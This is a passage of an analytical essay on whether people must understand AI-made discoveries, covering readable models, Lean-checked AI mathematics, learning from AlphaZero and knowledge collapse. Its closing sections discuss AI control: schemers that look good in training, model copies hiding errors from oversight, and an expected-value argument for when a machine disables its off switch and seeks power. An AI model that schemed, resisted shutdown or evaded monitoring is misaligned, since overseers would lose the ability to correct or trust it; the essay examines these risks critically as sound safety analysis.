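The table also shows that research under the requirement would be slower than machines could go alone, but with understanding at 10 per cent it would still move about nine times faster than it did before machines. Whether the lost speed is worth giving up depends on how the loss compounds over many years.

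### When experiments take longer than understanding

If machines must wait for experiments anyway, the extra wait for people to understand may hardly matter. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues that intelligence cannot remove the delay from experiments. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) gives the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. A cleverer physicist might have made the prediction sooner, but someone would still have had to build the machine that found the particle.

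Luuk simulated agents that search for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. More intelligent agents choose better hypotheses, but each test takes every agent the same time. An agent picks the best hypothesis with probability *β*, its level of intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are useful, its chance of choosing a useful one is *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. When one hypothesis in ten is useful, an agent with *β* = 0.9 succeeds 91 per cent of the time and one with *β* = 0.1 succeeds 19 per cent of the time, so the more intelligent agent makes progress about five times as fast. Its advantage grows as useful hypotheses become rarer, but never exceeds a factor of nine, the ratio of the two intelligence levels.

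Slow tests delayed even an agent that always made the best choice. It needed 9.4 units of time to finish in the digital setting, but 902 when Luuk made each test a hundred times longer to represent physical experiments.

The same point applies to the 100-week project. Suppose it consists of 50 weeks of thinking, 40 weeks of experiments and ten weeks of understanding, and machines speed up only the thinking, cutting it to half a week. The project then takes 50.5 weeks if people must understand the result and 40.5 if they need not. Waiting for people therefore adds about a quarter to the total, but it would add far more if there were no experiments. People could shorten the delay by studying the result while the experiments run. A strict version of the rule might not allow this, because giving patients a drug in a trial already means relying on it.

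Luuk's simulation also gives some support to the view that limiting knowledge to what people understand would slow progress. Luuk added compulsory delays in which an agent had to get authorisation before certain steps, much as a machine would under a comprehension requirement. In the digital setting, these delays cut a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The more intelligent agent wastes little time on bad ideas, so waiting for permission takes up a larger share of its time. Luuk recommends such delays as a safety measure, so the slowdown is partly intended. But the simulation shows that a comprehension requirement would slow progress most where machines are very capable and tests are quick, as in mathematics and software.

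The simulation cannot show how slow real experiments must be, because Luuk fixed the length of each test. Automated laboratories may shorten experiments, and a good theory may make some of them unnecessary. The model also leaves out the reuse of earlier results and discoveries made by reasoning alone. Still, its basic point is hard to dispute for drugs, crops and particle accelerators. The rate at which the table shows a comprehension requirement holding back progress should not be applied to all of science, because not every field works like software.

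### When understanding speeds up the work

People who understand what a machine is doing can sometimes make it work better. In 1975 the Dutch company Estel Hoogovens opened a highly automated steel mill and expected output to rise. As Michie and Johnston recount, the mill produced less than plants with traditional controls. The operators did not understand the theory behind the control program, so they stood back and intervened late, only when things were clearly going wrong. Some left their posts. The consultants who investigated recommended displays to help operators understand why the system made its decisions.

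Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes her work on a large project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data were messy and included handwritten-style trouble reports and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most one per cent. The team gained much more by examining how the models reached their predictions, which exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data had come from. After several rounds of this, the most accurate models were also simple enough for people to read.

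Both examples count against the fifth premise, that understanding isn't worth the wait. But in both, people had to do the next piece of work themselves. The steelworkers operated the mill, and Rudin's colleagues cleaned the data. If a machine can find and correct faults in its own data, people speed it up only when they notice something it has missed. They might do this often, especially if the machine consistently misses some kinds of fault, but we can't infer how often from the steel mill or the grid.

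Showing that understanding is useful does not show that it should be compulsory. A company that could make better steel by training its operators has a good reason to train them even without a law. A rule helps only if people would otherwise neglect useful understanding. Rudin thinks they do, because many researchers assume that a readable model must be less accurate and never try to build one. She also says companies can charge more for a secret formula than for three rules that anyone could copy.

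### The accuracy cost of readable models

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability must conflict. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts just as well. The simpler model also leaves fewer chances for typing errors. If clerks mistype one answer in a hundred, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake.

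Her claim is about what she calls structured data with meaningful features, such as a table that lists each person's age, income and medical history. Recent comparisons on such data mostly find that readable models lose little or no accuracy. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports an accuracy score of 0.8430 for a readable model and 0.8430 to 0.8440 for four opaque ones. The readable model took a tenth of a second to assess 88,413 people, while one of the opaque models took more than nineteen minutes. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network designed to be readable, which matched a leading opaque model on some datasets and did slightly worse on others.

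Other comparisons find that readable models perform measurably worse. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the best opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 and a readable one 0.900. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. The gap is small, but it might matter to someone screening millions of people. The paper favours keeping the opaque model and adding a separate explanation of its predictions. Rudin rejects this approach because an explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

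The loss from using readable rules can also be concentrated in the less certain cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested a system for deciding what to do with donated kidneys, which used readable rules for 93.5 per cent of the organs. Its average decision cost, a measure that penalises bad decisions, was 9.1 per cent higher than that of an opaque model. Where the rules were most certain, they did essentially as well as the opaque model, and most of the loss came from the less certain cases. A hospital could therefore use readable rules for the easy decisions and give up very little, but it would still face the trade-off for the hard ones.

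Requiring readable models can slow training as well as reduce accuracy. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce especially simple models took much longer to train. They call this an "interpretability tax". They compared the methods only with each other, so their results don't measure how much accuracy an opaque model would add.

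All of these models predict one thing from a table of facts that people had already chosen and named. Designing an accelerator or finding a new drug is a very different task. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, where it is much harder to define a readable model, though she thinks people can build in some forms of readability without losing accuracy. On this evidence, requiring models to be understandable would plausibly lose little in credit scoring, criminal justice and much of medicine. We can't infer how much it would lose on problems that people have never solved, because there is no readable solution to compare with the machine's.

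The closest thing to a measurement for today's general systems comes from studies of the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score this text on whether a person could follow it and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. The leading models they tested did well on both, though they warned that changes in training or design could reverse this. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) gives some support for the warning. Models trained only to get the right answer wrote the least readable reasoning, and models trained to write down the reasoning they actually used wrote the most readable. The differences were small, and a method that rewarded both aims improved accuracy and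 one measure of how faithfully the text reflected the model's reasoning. Developers may therefore be able to keep reasoning readable with little loss of accuracy for now. In both papers, however, a language model did the scoring, and it may rate an argument as clear when most people could not follow it.

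## Whether people can check or learn what machines discover

Readable reasoning helps only if somebody has time to read it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about a theory in physics, and requiring people to understand it first could hold it up for years. People could avoid the wait by checking that the result is right without understanding it, or shorten the wait by learning from machines more quickly.

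### How a computer checks a proof nobody has read

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They first define an even number as one that equals some whole number added to itself. Then they state the theorem and give the proof. If the first number is *r* + *r* and the second is *s* + *s*, rearranging their sum gives (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*), which is a whole number added to itself. Lean checks that every step follows from a definition, an earlier theorem or a basic rule of logic, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

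A small part of Lean called the kernel does the final check. Anyone who trusts the kernel can ignore who wrote the proof and how long it is, but they still have to read the definitions and the theorem. If the definition of "even" mistakenly included every number, Lean would accept a proof that 3 + 4 is even.

A Lean file can also contain gaps, because an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step. When OpenAI released proofs for ten old problems in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that they contained no such gaps. An author can also add an assumption as an axiom, so a careful reader uses Lean to list the axioms.

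Until recently, few people used this method on new research, because translating a proof into Lean took experts a long time. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) still described research-level proofs as hard to judge without expert review. In May, a paper from Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, but it was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. By autumn, machines could do the translation. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing some 13 million lines of code, and experts accepted the result. By November, Anthropic said it could do the same job in 30 hours.

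Formal checking also finds mistakes that human reviewers miss. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, takes up tens of thousands of pages. The startup Axiom Math reported finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalising it. Mathematicians had relied on the theorem for decades although, according to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood the whole proof. A rule requiring human comprehension would have allowed this only if it counted understanding spread across many specialists.

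### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and so claimed some success on roughly one in eleven. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27 per cent. Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the results, though Quanta Magazine puts that share at about a third.

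OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company said it had found the problems in an internal audit, though a later report credits outside experts.

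Three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn, but nobody can calculate the error rate until people or computers have checked the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an authority on Lean, went through thirty of the manuscripts in his field. Infobae reports that he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. He expected the community to take time to accept the results.

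By late November, mathematicians had not yet reached a general verdict. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some proofs to contain possibly serious errors. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof, which are the majority.

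Bad writing slows human review. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), written by a mathematician, describes a senior colleague's attempt to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. If specialists can't follow a paper on their own subject, a formal proof may be the only check available for some time.

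### Whether the computer checked the right theorem

A Lean proof verifies only its formal statement, which may not match the original problem. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

Some formal statements are easy to compare with the claims they are meant to express. One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros lie on a single line, where the real part is 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof of a weaker statement, that none has a real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses a definition of the zeta function that was already in Lean's standard mathematical library. A number theorist can compare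 those nine lines with the intended claim in an afternoon, and Lean checks the proof.

In September, OpenAI announced a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down after a finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the proof and 17 more to formalise and verify it. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team compared the written paper with the Lean code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), they show that one step in the paper claims a stronger estimate than the code proves, so the code cannot guarantee that the paper is correct.

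Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI said its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who study the paper are learning an argument that no computer has checked, and the argument that Lean accepted exists only as code, which is much harder to learn from.

The 1,147-page proof is the clearest case of people accepting a result they don't fully understand. It concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI says its model proved that the theory is mathematically sound, though the model left open a second part of the problem, about the masses of particles. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* recounts that OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the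 proof. They checked that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. After fifteen days they said they were satisfied, although they did "not claim to fully understand" the written proof. OpenAI had chosen the committee, and the written proof remained unpublished, but the committee released the code for others to inspect.

These cases greatly weaken the argument that caution must slow mathematics. In the Navier–Stokes case, formal checking took about a fifth as long as the model took to find the solution. By the Amdahl calculation, a step that short barely slows the whole process, and machines can speed it up further. Once Lean has verified a theorem's proof and people have read the theorem's statement, other machines can build on it without waiting for anyone to learn why it is true.

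### Results without a proof to check

Physicists trusted Yang–Mills theory long before OpenAI's announcement because its predictions matched their experiments extremely well. Even when a formal proof shows that a theory's equations make sense, only experiments can show that nature follows them.

Outside mathematics, people usually lack even a formal statement to prove. Nobody can write "this drug is safe" in Lean without a complete description of the human body and of every patient who might take the drug. A trial can verify some things about a drug that nobody understands, but it can miss rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000 and 3,000 people take it in a trial, there is about a 74 per cent chance that it kills none of them. A chemist who understood the mechanism might predict the danger, so a trial is only a partial substitute for understanding the drug.

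Some claims are also hard to verify because checking takes as much work as finding the answer. To confirm that a move in Thompson's chess table delays defeat as long as possible, someone has to work through the same positions again. A faster computer can repeat the calculation, but people learn only that two programs agree.

Software falls between mathematics and medicine in how easily people can check it. Programmers can test a program automatically and sometimes prove that it meets a specification, but they must first decide what it should do. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Human review may explain part of this gap, since somebody usually has to approve code before a company ships it. But testing and product decisions also take time,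 and the lack of a matching rise in downloads suggests that users didn't want much of the extra software. We therefore can't infer from the study how much faster releases would rise if nobody reviewed the code.

Review matters less when programmers already have a reliable standard to test against. For example, one engineer supervised the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. A ported program should behave like the original, so a computer can run both and compare the results. If a company asks for a new product, people have to judge whether it does what they wanted, and they may only find out what they wanted by using it.

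### Machines that help people check

If checking is too much work for people, machines might do most of it. Christiano, who gave the example of the inscrutable accelerator design, proposed a method called iterated amplification. A person first trains an AI weak enough for the person to judge its work. Once the AI is about as capable as the person, several copies of it help the person judge a slightly better AI. Copies of the better AI then help train the next one. Christiano hopes that the person and the copies together will always be more capable than the AI they are training, and that each new AI will keep trying to do what people want.

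For example, suppose a person has to judge a thousand-page argument but can check only two pages. Some assistants can each take two pages and report whether the reasoning holds, while others check that the pieces fit together. The person then reads a short summary and can ask for more detail wherever it looks doubtful.

If each assistant checked two pages, the 1,147-page proof would need 574 assistants. If each gave the right verdict 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all 574 were right would be 0.3 per cent. But the person could give each piece to several assistants and take a majority vote. The chance that every majority verdict is right would then be about 84 per cent with three assistants per piece and over 99 per cent with five.

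This calculation assumes that the assistants make their mistakes independently. Copies of one model probably won't, because a flaw that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the rest. If the model has learned to overlook or hide a certain kind of error, adding more copies to the vote won't help. Its successors may also inherit the flaw, since it helps to train them. This is the most serious objection to iterated amplification. Christiano himself says that the human role becomes minimal by the end of training, when copies of the AI are in effect overseeing the AI. At that point people can no longer check whether the method has worked and have to trust its results.

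Using a different model as the checker might help, but if the two disagree, people have to decide which to believe. The mathematician in Information Age asked ChatGPT about one of OpenAI's high-profile results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". The older model may have caught a real mistake, or it may have failed to follow a more capable model's reasoning. A Lean proof could settle the matter, because Lean's proof-checking kernel is simple enough for people to inspect and doesn't change when the models improve, but few other fields have a comparable checker.

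Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that human oversight need not slow AI development. In his view, people can choose the goals, watch the research while it continues, and take their time deciding which products to put into use, without having to approve each experiment or line of code.

Drexler's argument is strongest when a research result does nothing until somebody deploys it. A new drug molecule, for example, can sit in a database for a year while machines design others. The argument is much weaker when one week's research produces the AI that does the next week's, because the researchers then use the result before people have reviewed it and, like Wiener's driver, may react too late.

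Late review can also mean discarding a lot of work. OpenAI's sign error invalidated two other papers. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI's solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other unconfirmed results from the same release. Mathematicians can easily withdraw the paper if either result is wrong, but fixing a factory built around a faulty result would be much harder.

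### Teaching people what the machine knows

Even a perfect checker would not show people why a result holds. The best evidence that they can learn this from a machine comes from a chess experiment.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach four grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. They looked for patterns in the program's internal calculations that accompanied particular plans, and called them concepts. They kept only concepts that contained something missing from human games and that a second program could learn from examples.

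Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. The scores, worked out here from the published percentages, were:

| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
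|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Three of the four were rated between 2700 and 2800, among the strongest players alive, so they had little left to learn from other people.

The grandmasters' comments show that at least some of the improvement came from understanding. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn would soon chase it away. One grandmaster immediately chose the natural square instead, but after seeing the program's analysis, explained that the pawn's advance would weaken Black's position and give White something to attack. This player solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, but later solved two of four new ones.

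The numbers are small, and the fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle. Schut and colleagues had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's help, and the new puzzles may have been easier or harder than the old ones. They also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice. Some players mentioned the right move in their notes and then chose another, perhaps because they trusted their old habits more.

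The researchers had also picked concepts that looked teachable, so the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. It does show that they could learn some of it that nobody had found before. But the study appeared six years after AlphaZero did, and its students were some of the best players in the world. If specialists in medicine or physics needed that long for each new machine, they would always be studying one that newer ones had already replaced.

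An older chess project had a more discouraging result. For more than a century, experts had thought that a knight could hold out against two bishops from a certain defensive position. In 1983 Thompson's computer calculations showed that the bishops win, though they may need as many as 66 moves. John Roycroft, a British specialist in chess endings, worked with Michie to see whether an expert could master the ending by studying the resulting database. He could describe some stages of the win but never mastered the whole. The database gave him the best moves in every position but no explanation of why they worked. Schut and colleagues gave their grandmasters more help by first picking out positions that shared an idea.

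Professional Go players have learned from machines outside any experiment. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. The quality of play improved markedly after 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Players also tried more moves that had never appeared in earlier games, and these were better than the new moves players had tried before AlphaGo's win.

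A player can raise this score by copying a program's openings, so a higher score doesn't prove that the player understands the game better. But the increase in new moves suggests that the programs led professionals to question old habits. The programs are still far stronger than any human, so Go does not meet Wiener's condition.

Chess and Go also make it easier for students to learn, because the rules never change, a game ends within hours, and a program can show what would have happened after a different move. A doctor who wants to learn why a machine recommended a treatment can't see how the same patient would have done on a different one. Medicine has one advantage over a chess database, though, because doctors already know a great deal about causes and can often connect a new result to something familiar.

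### Whether people will keep learning

Learning from machines takes effort, and people have less reason to make that effort when a machine will give them the answer. Two economic models from 2026 describe how this could affect knowledge as a whole.

Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, assume that AI condenses existing knowledge and that people combine what is left into new ideas. Too little condensed knowledge gives researchers few ideas to work with, and too much overwhelms them. They write the productivity of a researcher as

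*f*(*x*) = *F*₀ exp(−*b*[ln(*x*/*x*₀)]² + *a* ln(*x*/*x*₀))

Here *x* is the amount of condensed knowledge, *x*₀ is a reference level and *F*₀ is a constant that sets the scale. The term with *a* represents the benefit of more ideas to combine, and the term with *b* represents the burden of taking them in. Productivity peaks where the two balance, at *x* = *x*₀ exp(*a*/2*b*). In a middle range just short of this point, faster AI progress makes each researcher less productive because it filters out material that would have been useful. Total growth still rises, but more people have to work in research to sustain it.

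The model assumes that only human brains create new knowledge. OpenAI's manuscripts make this hard to accept for mathematics, even if many turn out to be flawed. The model may still describe fields in which machines mainly search and summarise.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) give a more worrying account in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge that applies to everyone, such as how shares and bonds work, and specific knowledge of one person's situation, such as how soon they will need their savings. Each kind is more useful to someone who has more of the other. People usually acquire both through the same effort, and part of what they learn adds to the stock of knowledge that everyone can use.

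A programmer who spends a day tracking down a rare fault fixes her own program and learns something about that kind of fault. If she posts the solution online, thousands of others may benefit, though she gains almost nothing when they do. If an AI could fix her program in a minute, she would be better off using it. But she would learn less and have nothing to post, so the others would never get the explanation.

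General knowledge also goes out of date, because programs change, new diseases appear and markets behave differently. People must keep adding to it to keep it useful. If they add less, it shrinks, which makes learning less rewarding, so they add even less. In the model, a community can sustain its general knowledge only if it starts above a certain level. Otherwise, that knowledge dwindles towards nothing. More accurate AI advice raises the level needed. If people readily cut back their learning and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge dwindles towards nothing wherever the community starts.

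The advice improves each person's decisions today, but the harm comes later. The model therefore has a best level of accuracy, beyond which better AI leaves people worse off in the long run. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) sets out a policy based on this result, in which a government would first suspend AI that gives personal recommendations, so that general knowledge could recover, and then permanently limit its accuracy. This is an extreme measure to base on a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and patients could reasonably object to being denied the most accurate diagnosis. A gentler remedy is to give people better ways to share what they learn, which always helps in the model without making the advice worse.

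There is some evidence that the first stage of this process has begun. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, as people turned to AI. Another study found a similar decline on Wikipedia, in subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These studies measure how much people read and write in public, not how much they know. A programmer who asks an AI to explain a bug may learn as much as one who reads an old answer on Stack Overflow.

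The model's main weakness is that it assumes general knowledge comes from human effort. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider machines that produce knowledge themselves, and find that the same forces operate as long as machines cannot fully replace human effort. In that case, some general knowledge survives the collapse because the machines keep producing it. If machines became better than people at every kind of discovery, decisions might stay good even though hardly anybody understood them.

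People would then have trouble checking what the machines produced. Someone must read the nine lines that state the zeta theorem and recognise that they match what mathematicians meant, which takes years of training. Acemoglu and colleagues find that AI erodes knowledge without destroying it where people have to keep learning regardless of what the machines can do, as in professions with compulsory training. A comprehension requirement limited to specialists would have the same effect. It would delay some results but give young mathematicians a reason to learn number theory even when a machine can already answer their questions.

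## Whether people can control a system faster and more capable than themselves

A machine that trades shares or runs a power grid keeps acting while people study what it has done, unlike a theorem, which stays the same however long mathematicians take to read its proof. Several writers argue that if such a machine were much faster and more capable than people, nobody could control it at all.

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* gives three reasons why whoever built the first superintelligence would not possess it for long, if at all. First, anyone who tried to control it would be competing against an opponent that is faster and better at strategy. Second, even if the machine had exactly the goals people wanted, it would think too quickly and too deeply for them to have much real control over it. Third, competition pushes companies and states to hand decisions over to machines and neglect safeguards.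 The third reason depends on what people choose to delegate under competition, but the first two would apply even to a single machine with no rivals.

### The argument from speed

Chin and colleagues say control needs a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. This loop can break if it runs too slowly. A manager may be working from last month's figures, or may give the right order too late. A fast enough machine leaves people no time to decide, even if it hides nothing and its off switch works.

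Aguirre asks the reader to imagine a chief executive whose company runs 50 times faster than she does. The table also includes a company that runs 300 times faster, which is closer to the speed he expects of a superintelligence.

| What the chief executive does | Time that passes in a company 50 times faster | Time that passes in a company 300 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a memo for five minutes | 4 hours | 25 hours |
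| Attends a one-hour meeting | 2 days | 12 days |
| Sleeps for eight hours | 17 days | 100 days |
| Takes a two-week holiday | nearly 2 years | more than 11 years |

In Clark's (2025) retelling of the story in *Import AI 435*, her staff mean well, but they find ways around her because the company cannot keep stopping for someone who is so rarely available. Suppose they have twenty questions for her in each eight-hour day. She experiences that day as less than ten minutes, so she has less than half a minute for each question. Her staff will soon ask her only the questions they consider important. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls the comparison "quite persuasive".

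The comparison assumes that everything in the company speeds up together. Staff who think fifty times faster still have to wait for concrete to set and for customers to decide, and these delays give a slow boss time to catch up. The comparison fits software, finance and computer security better than farming or construction.

A boss also doesn't have to approve every act. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, count limits set in advance as a form of control, alongside intervention in real time. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, give the example of fly-by-wire aircraft, in which a computer turns the pilot's inputs into movements of the wings and tail. The pilot sets boundaries and leaves the details to the computer. Stock exchanges have a similar safeguard against trading programs that act faster than any regulator. In the United States, they normally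 halt trading automatically for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. The chief executive could likewise cap her company's spending and have its computers freeze the accounts if anyone exceeded the cap while she slept.

The newsletter Understanding AI applies this division of labour to war. Machines would make split-second tactical decisions, as Waymo's driverless cars already do on the road, while generals would decide which part of the battlefield to send them to and what kinds of target to attack. One reader objected that this assumes machines will never be better than generals at strategy. If machines did become better, generals could still keep those decisions, but they would fight less well than they could, and an enemy might let machines decide.

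Limits set in advance can fail because whoever sets them has to foresee what they need to prevent. If the chief executive forbids payments over a million dollars, her staff may split a ten-million-dollar purchase into eleven smaller payments, perhaps in good faith. By the time she wakes up, they could have been doing this for two weeks. The more capable her staff are, the more ways they will find to do things her rules don't cover. She could instead permit only the actions on a list, which would close most of the gaps but also rule out good ideas that nobody had thought to list.

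Another remedy is to make the company stop regularly so that she can catch up. Suppose it works for one of its own weeks, which takes 3.4 hours of her time, and then waits while she spends an hour reviewing the results. Even with the stops, it averages about 38 times her speed. If the review takes her ten hours, the figure falls to about 13. Regular stops would preserve much of the gain from fast machines, provided that people can review a week of the machines' work in a few hours. She would also need colleagues to take over at night.

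### The argument from judgment

Extra time would not help a boss who can't tell good work from bad. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies the risks of AI, illustrates this with a hypothetical in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, published on Cold Takes. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to help. The child must hire someone to run the company and make the decisions a parent would make, such as where the child lives and goes to school. Many people apply, and the child has to choose among them through interviews and trial tasks, without references.

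Cotra sorts the applicants into saints, sycophants and schemers. Saints want what is good for the child in the long run. Sycophants want to please the child now, or to satisfy the letter of the child's instructions, regardless of later consequences. Schemers want the company for their own purposes. If the child hires whoever offers the best-sounding business plan, a schemer can get the job by presenting the same plan a saint would. The child may not discover the mistake until adulthood, after the money is gone.

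Developers face a similar problem when they train a model. They adjust its internal numbers until its behaviour scores well with people or on automatic tests. If people can't distinguish good behaviour from behaviour that merely looks good, the training rewards both. Rules may not help much, because people can only forbid what they can think of. An eight-year-old knows to forbid stealing, but has probably never heard of a manager issuing new shares cheaply to a friend until the original owner's stake is almost worthless.

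Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* suggests two safeguards for the child. The child could limit what the new manager knows or has authority to do, while still getting the company run well. The child could also have the applicants criticise each other, and then would only have to check simple facts. If one applicant claims that another's last company went bankrupt, the child can check this without understanding how to run a company. This second safeguard works when somebody who knows the decisive fact has a reason to reveal it. If all the applicants are schemers who expect to share the money, they may all keep quiet.

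A test can be useful even if it often fails. Suppose ten applicants in a hundred are saints, and a test passes all of them and one in ten of the others. If a child picks at random from the nineteen who pass, the chance of hiring a saint is 53 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without the test. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what share of the models that training could produce would be saints. If the share were one in a thousand, a child using the same test would have only about a 1 per cent chance of hiring one.

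People have some advantages over the child. They can run copies of one model through thousands of tests, including tests whose answers they already know, and examine its internal calculations. The child can't do either with a job applicant, but can count on applicants being human, with familiar needs and a fear of prison.

The good behaviour of today's models is therefore encouraging but limited evidence. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* assesses the alignment of current models positively but expresses serious concern about future ones. If the only faults that matter are easy to detect and train away, alignment is a comparatively easy engineering problem. Cotra's story is about faults that people cannot detect, which become more likely as models take on work that nobody can judge.

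### The argument from conflict

A schemer who runs a company for a child has a further reason to mislead the child, who might dismiss him. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) applies the same reasoning to machines. People would probably use their power to disable or correct an AGI that had the wrong goals, so the AGI would have an incentive to take that power from them. With some kinds of power, such as military power, one side can gain only if the other loses.

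A little arithmetic shows why the machine needs no fear of death for this. Suppose it values finishing its task at *V* and being shut down at zero, and the probability that people will shut it down is *q*. If it leaves the off switch alone, its expected value is (1 − *q*)*V*. If it disables the switch at a cost *c*, its expected value is *V* − *c*. It does better by disabling the switch whenever

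*qV* > *c*

For a weak machine, *c* is large, because an attempt to disable the switch would probably fail and people would respond. A more capable machine can disable the switch more easily, which makes *c* smaller, so a machine may obey now and resist later even if its goals stay the same.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) sets out the wider argument in three premises. People will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents. Perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over people. The paper calls these premises plausible but not certain. It also suggests that a machine that repeatedly gains power while pursuing rewards might come to value power for its own sake, as some people do.

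Whether a machine resists human control depends on its goals, which come from training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that control over resources could help a system achieve some other objective, but says this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. In the arithmetic above, the machine resists because shutdown is worth nothing to it. If its designers make shutdown on request worth exactly *V*, the machine expects *V* whether or not people press the switch, so disabling the switch would only waste *c*. But if shutdown is worth slightly more than the task, the machine has a reason to provoke people into switching it off, and if shutdown is worth slightly less, a capable machine may still resist.

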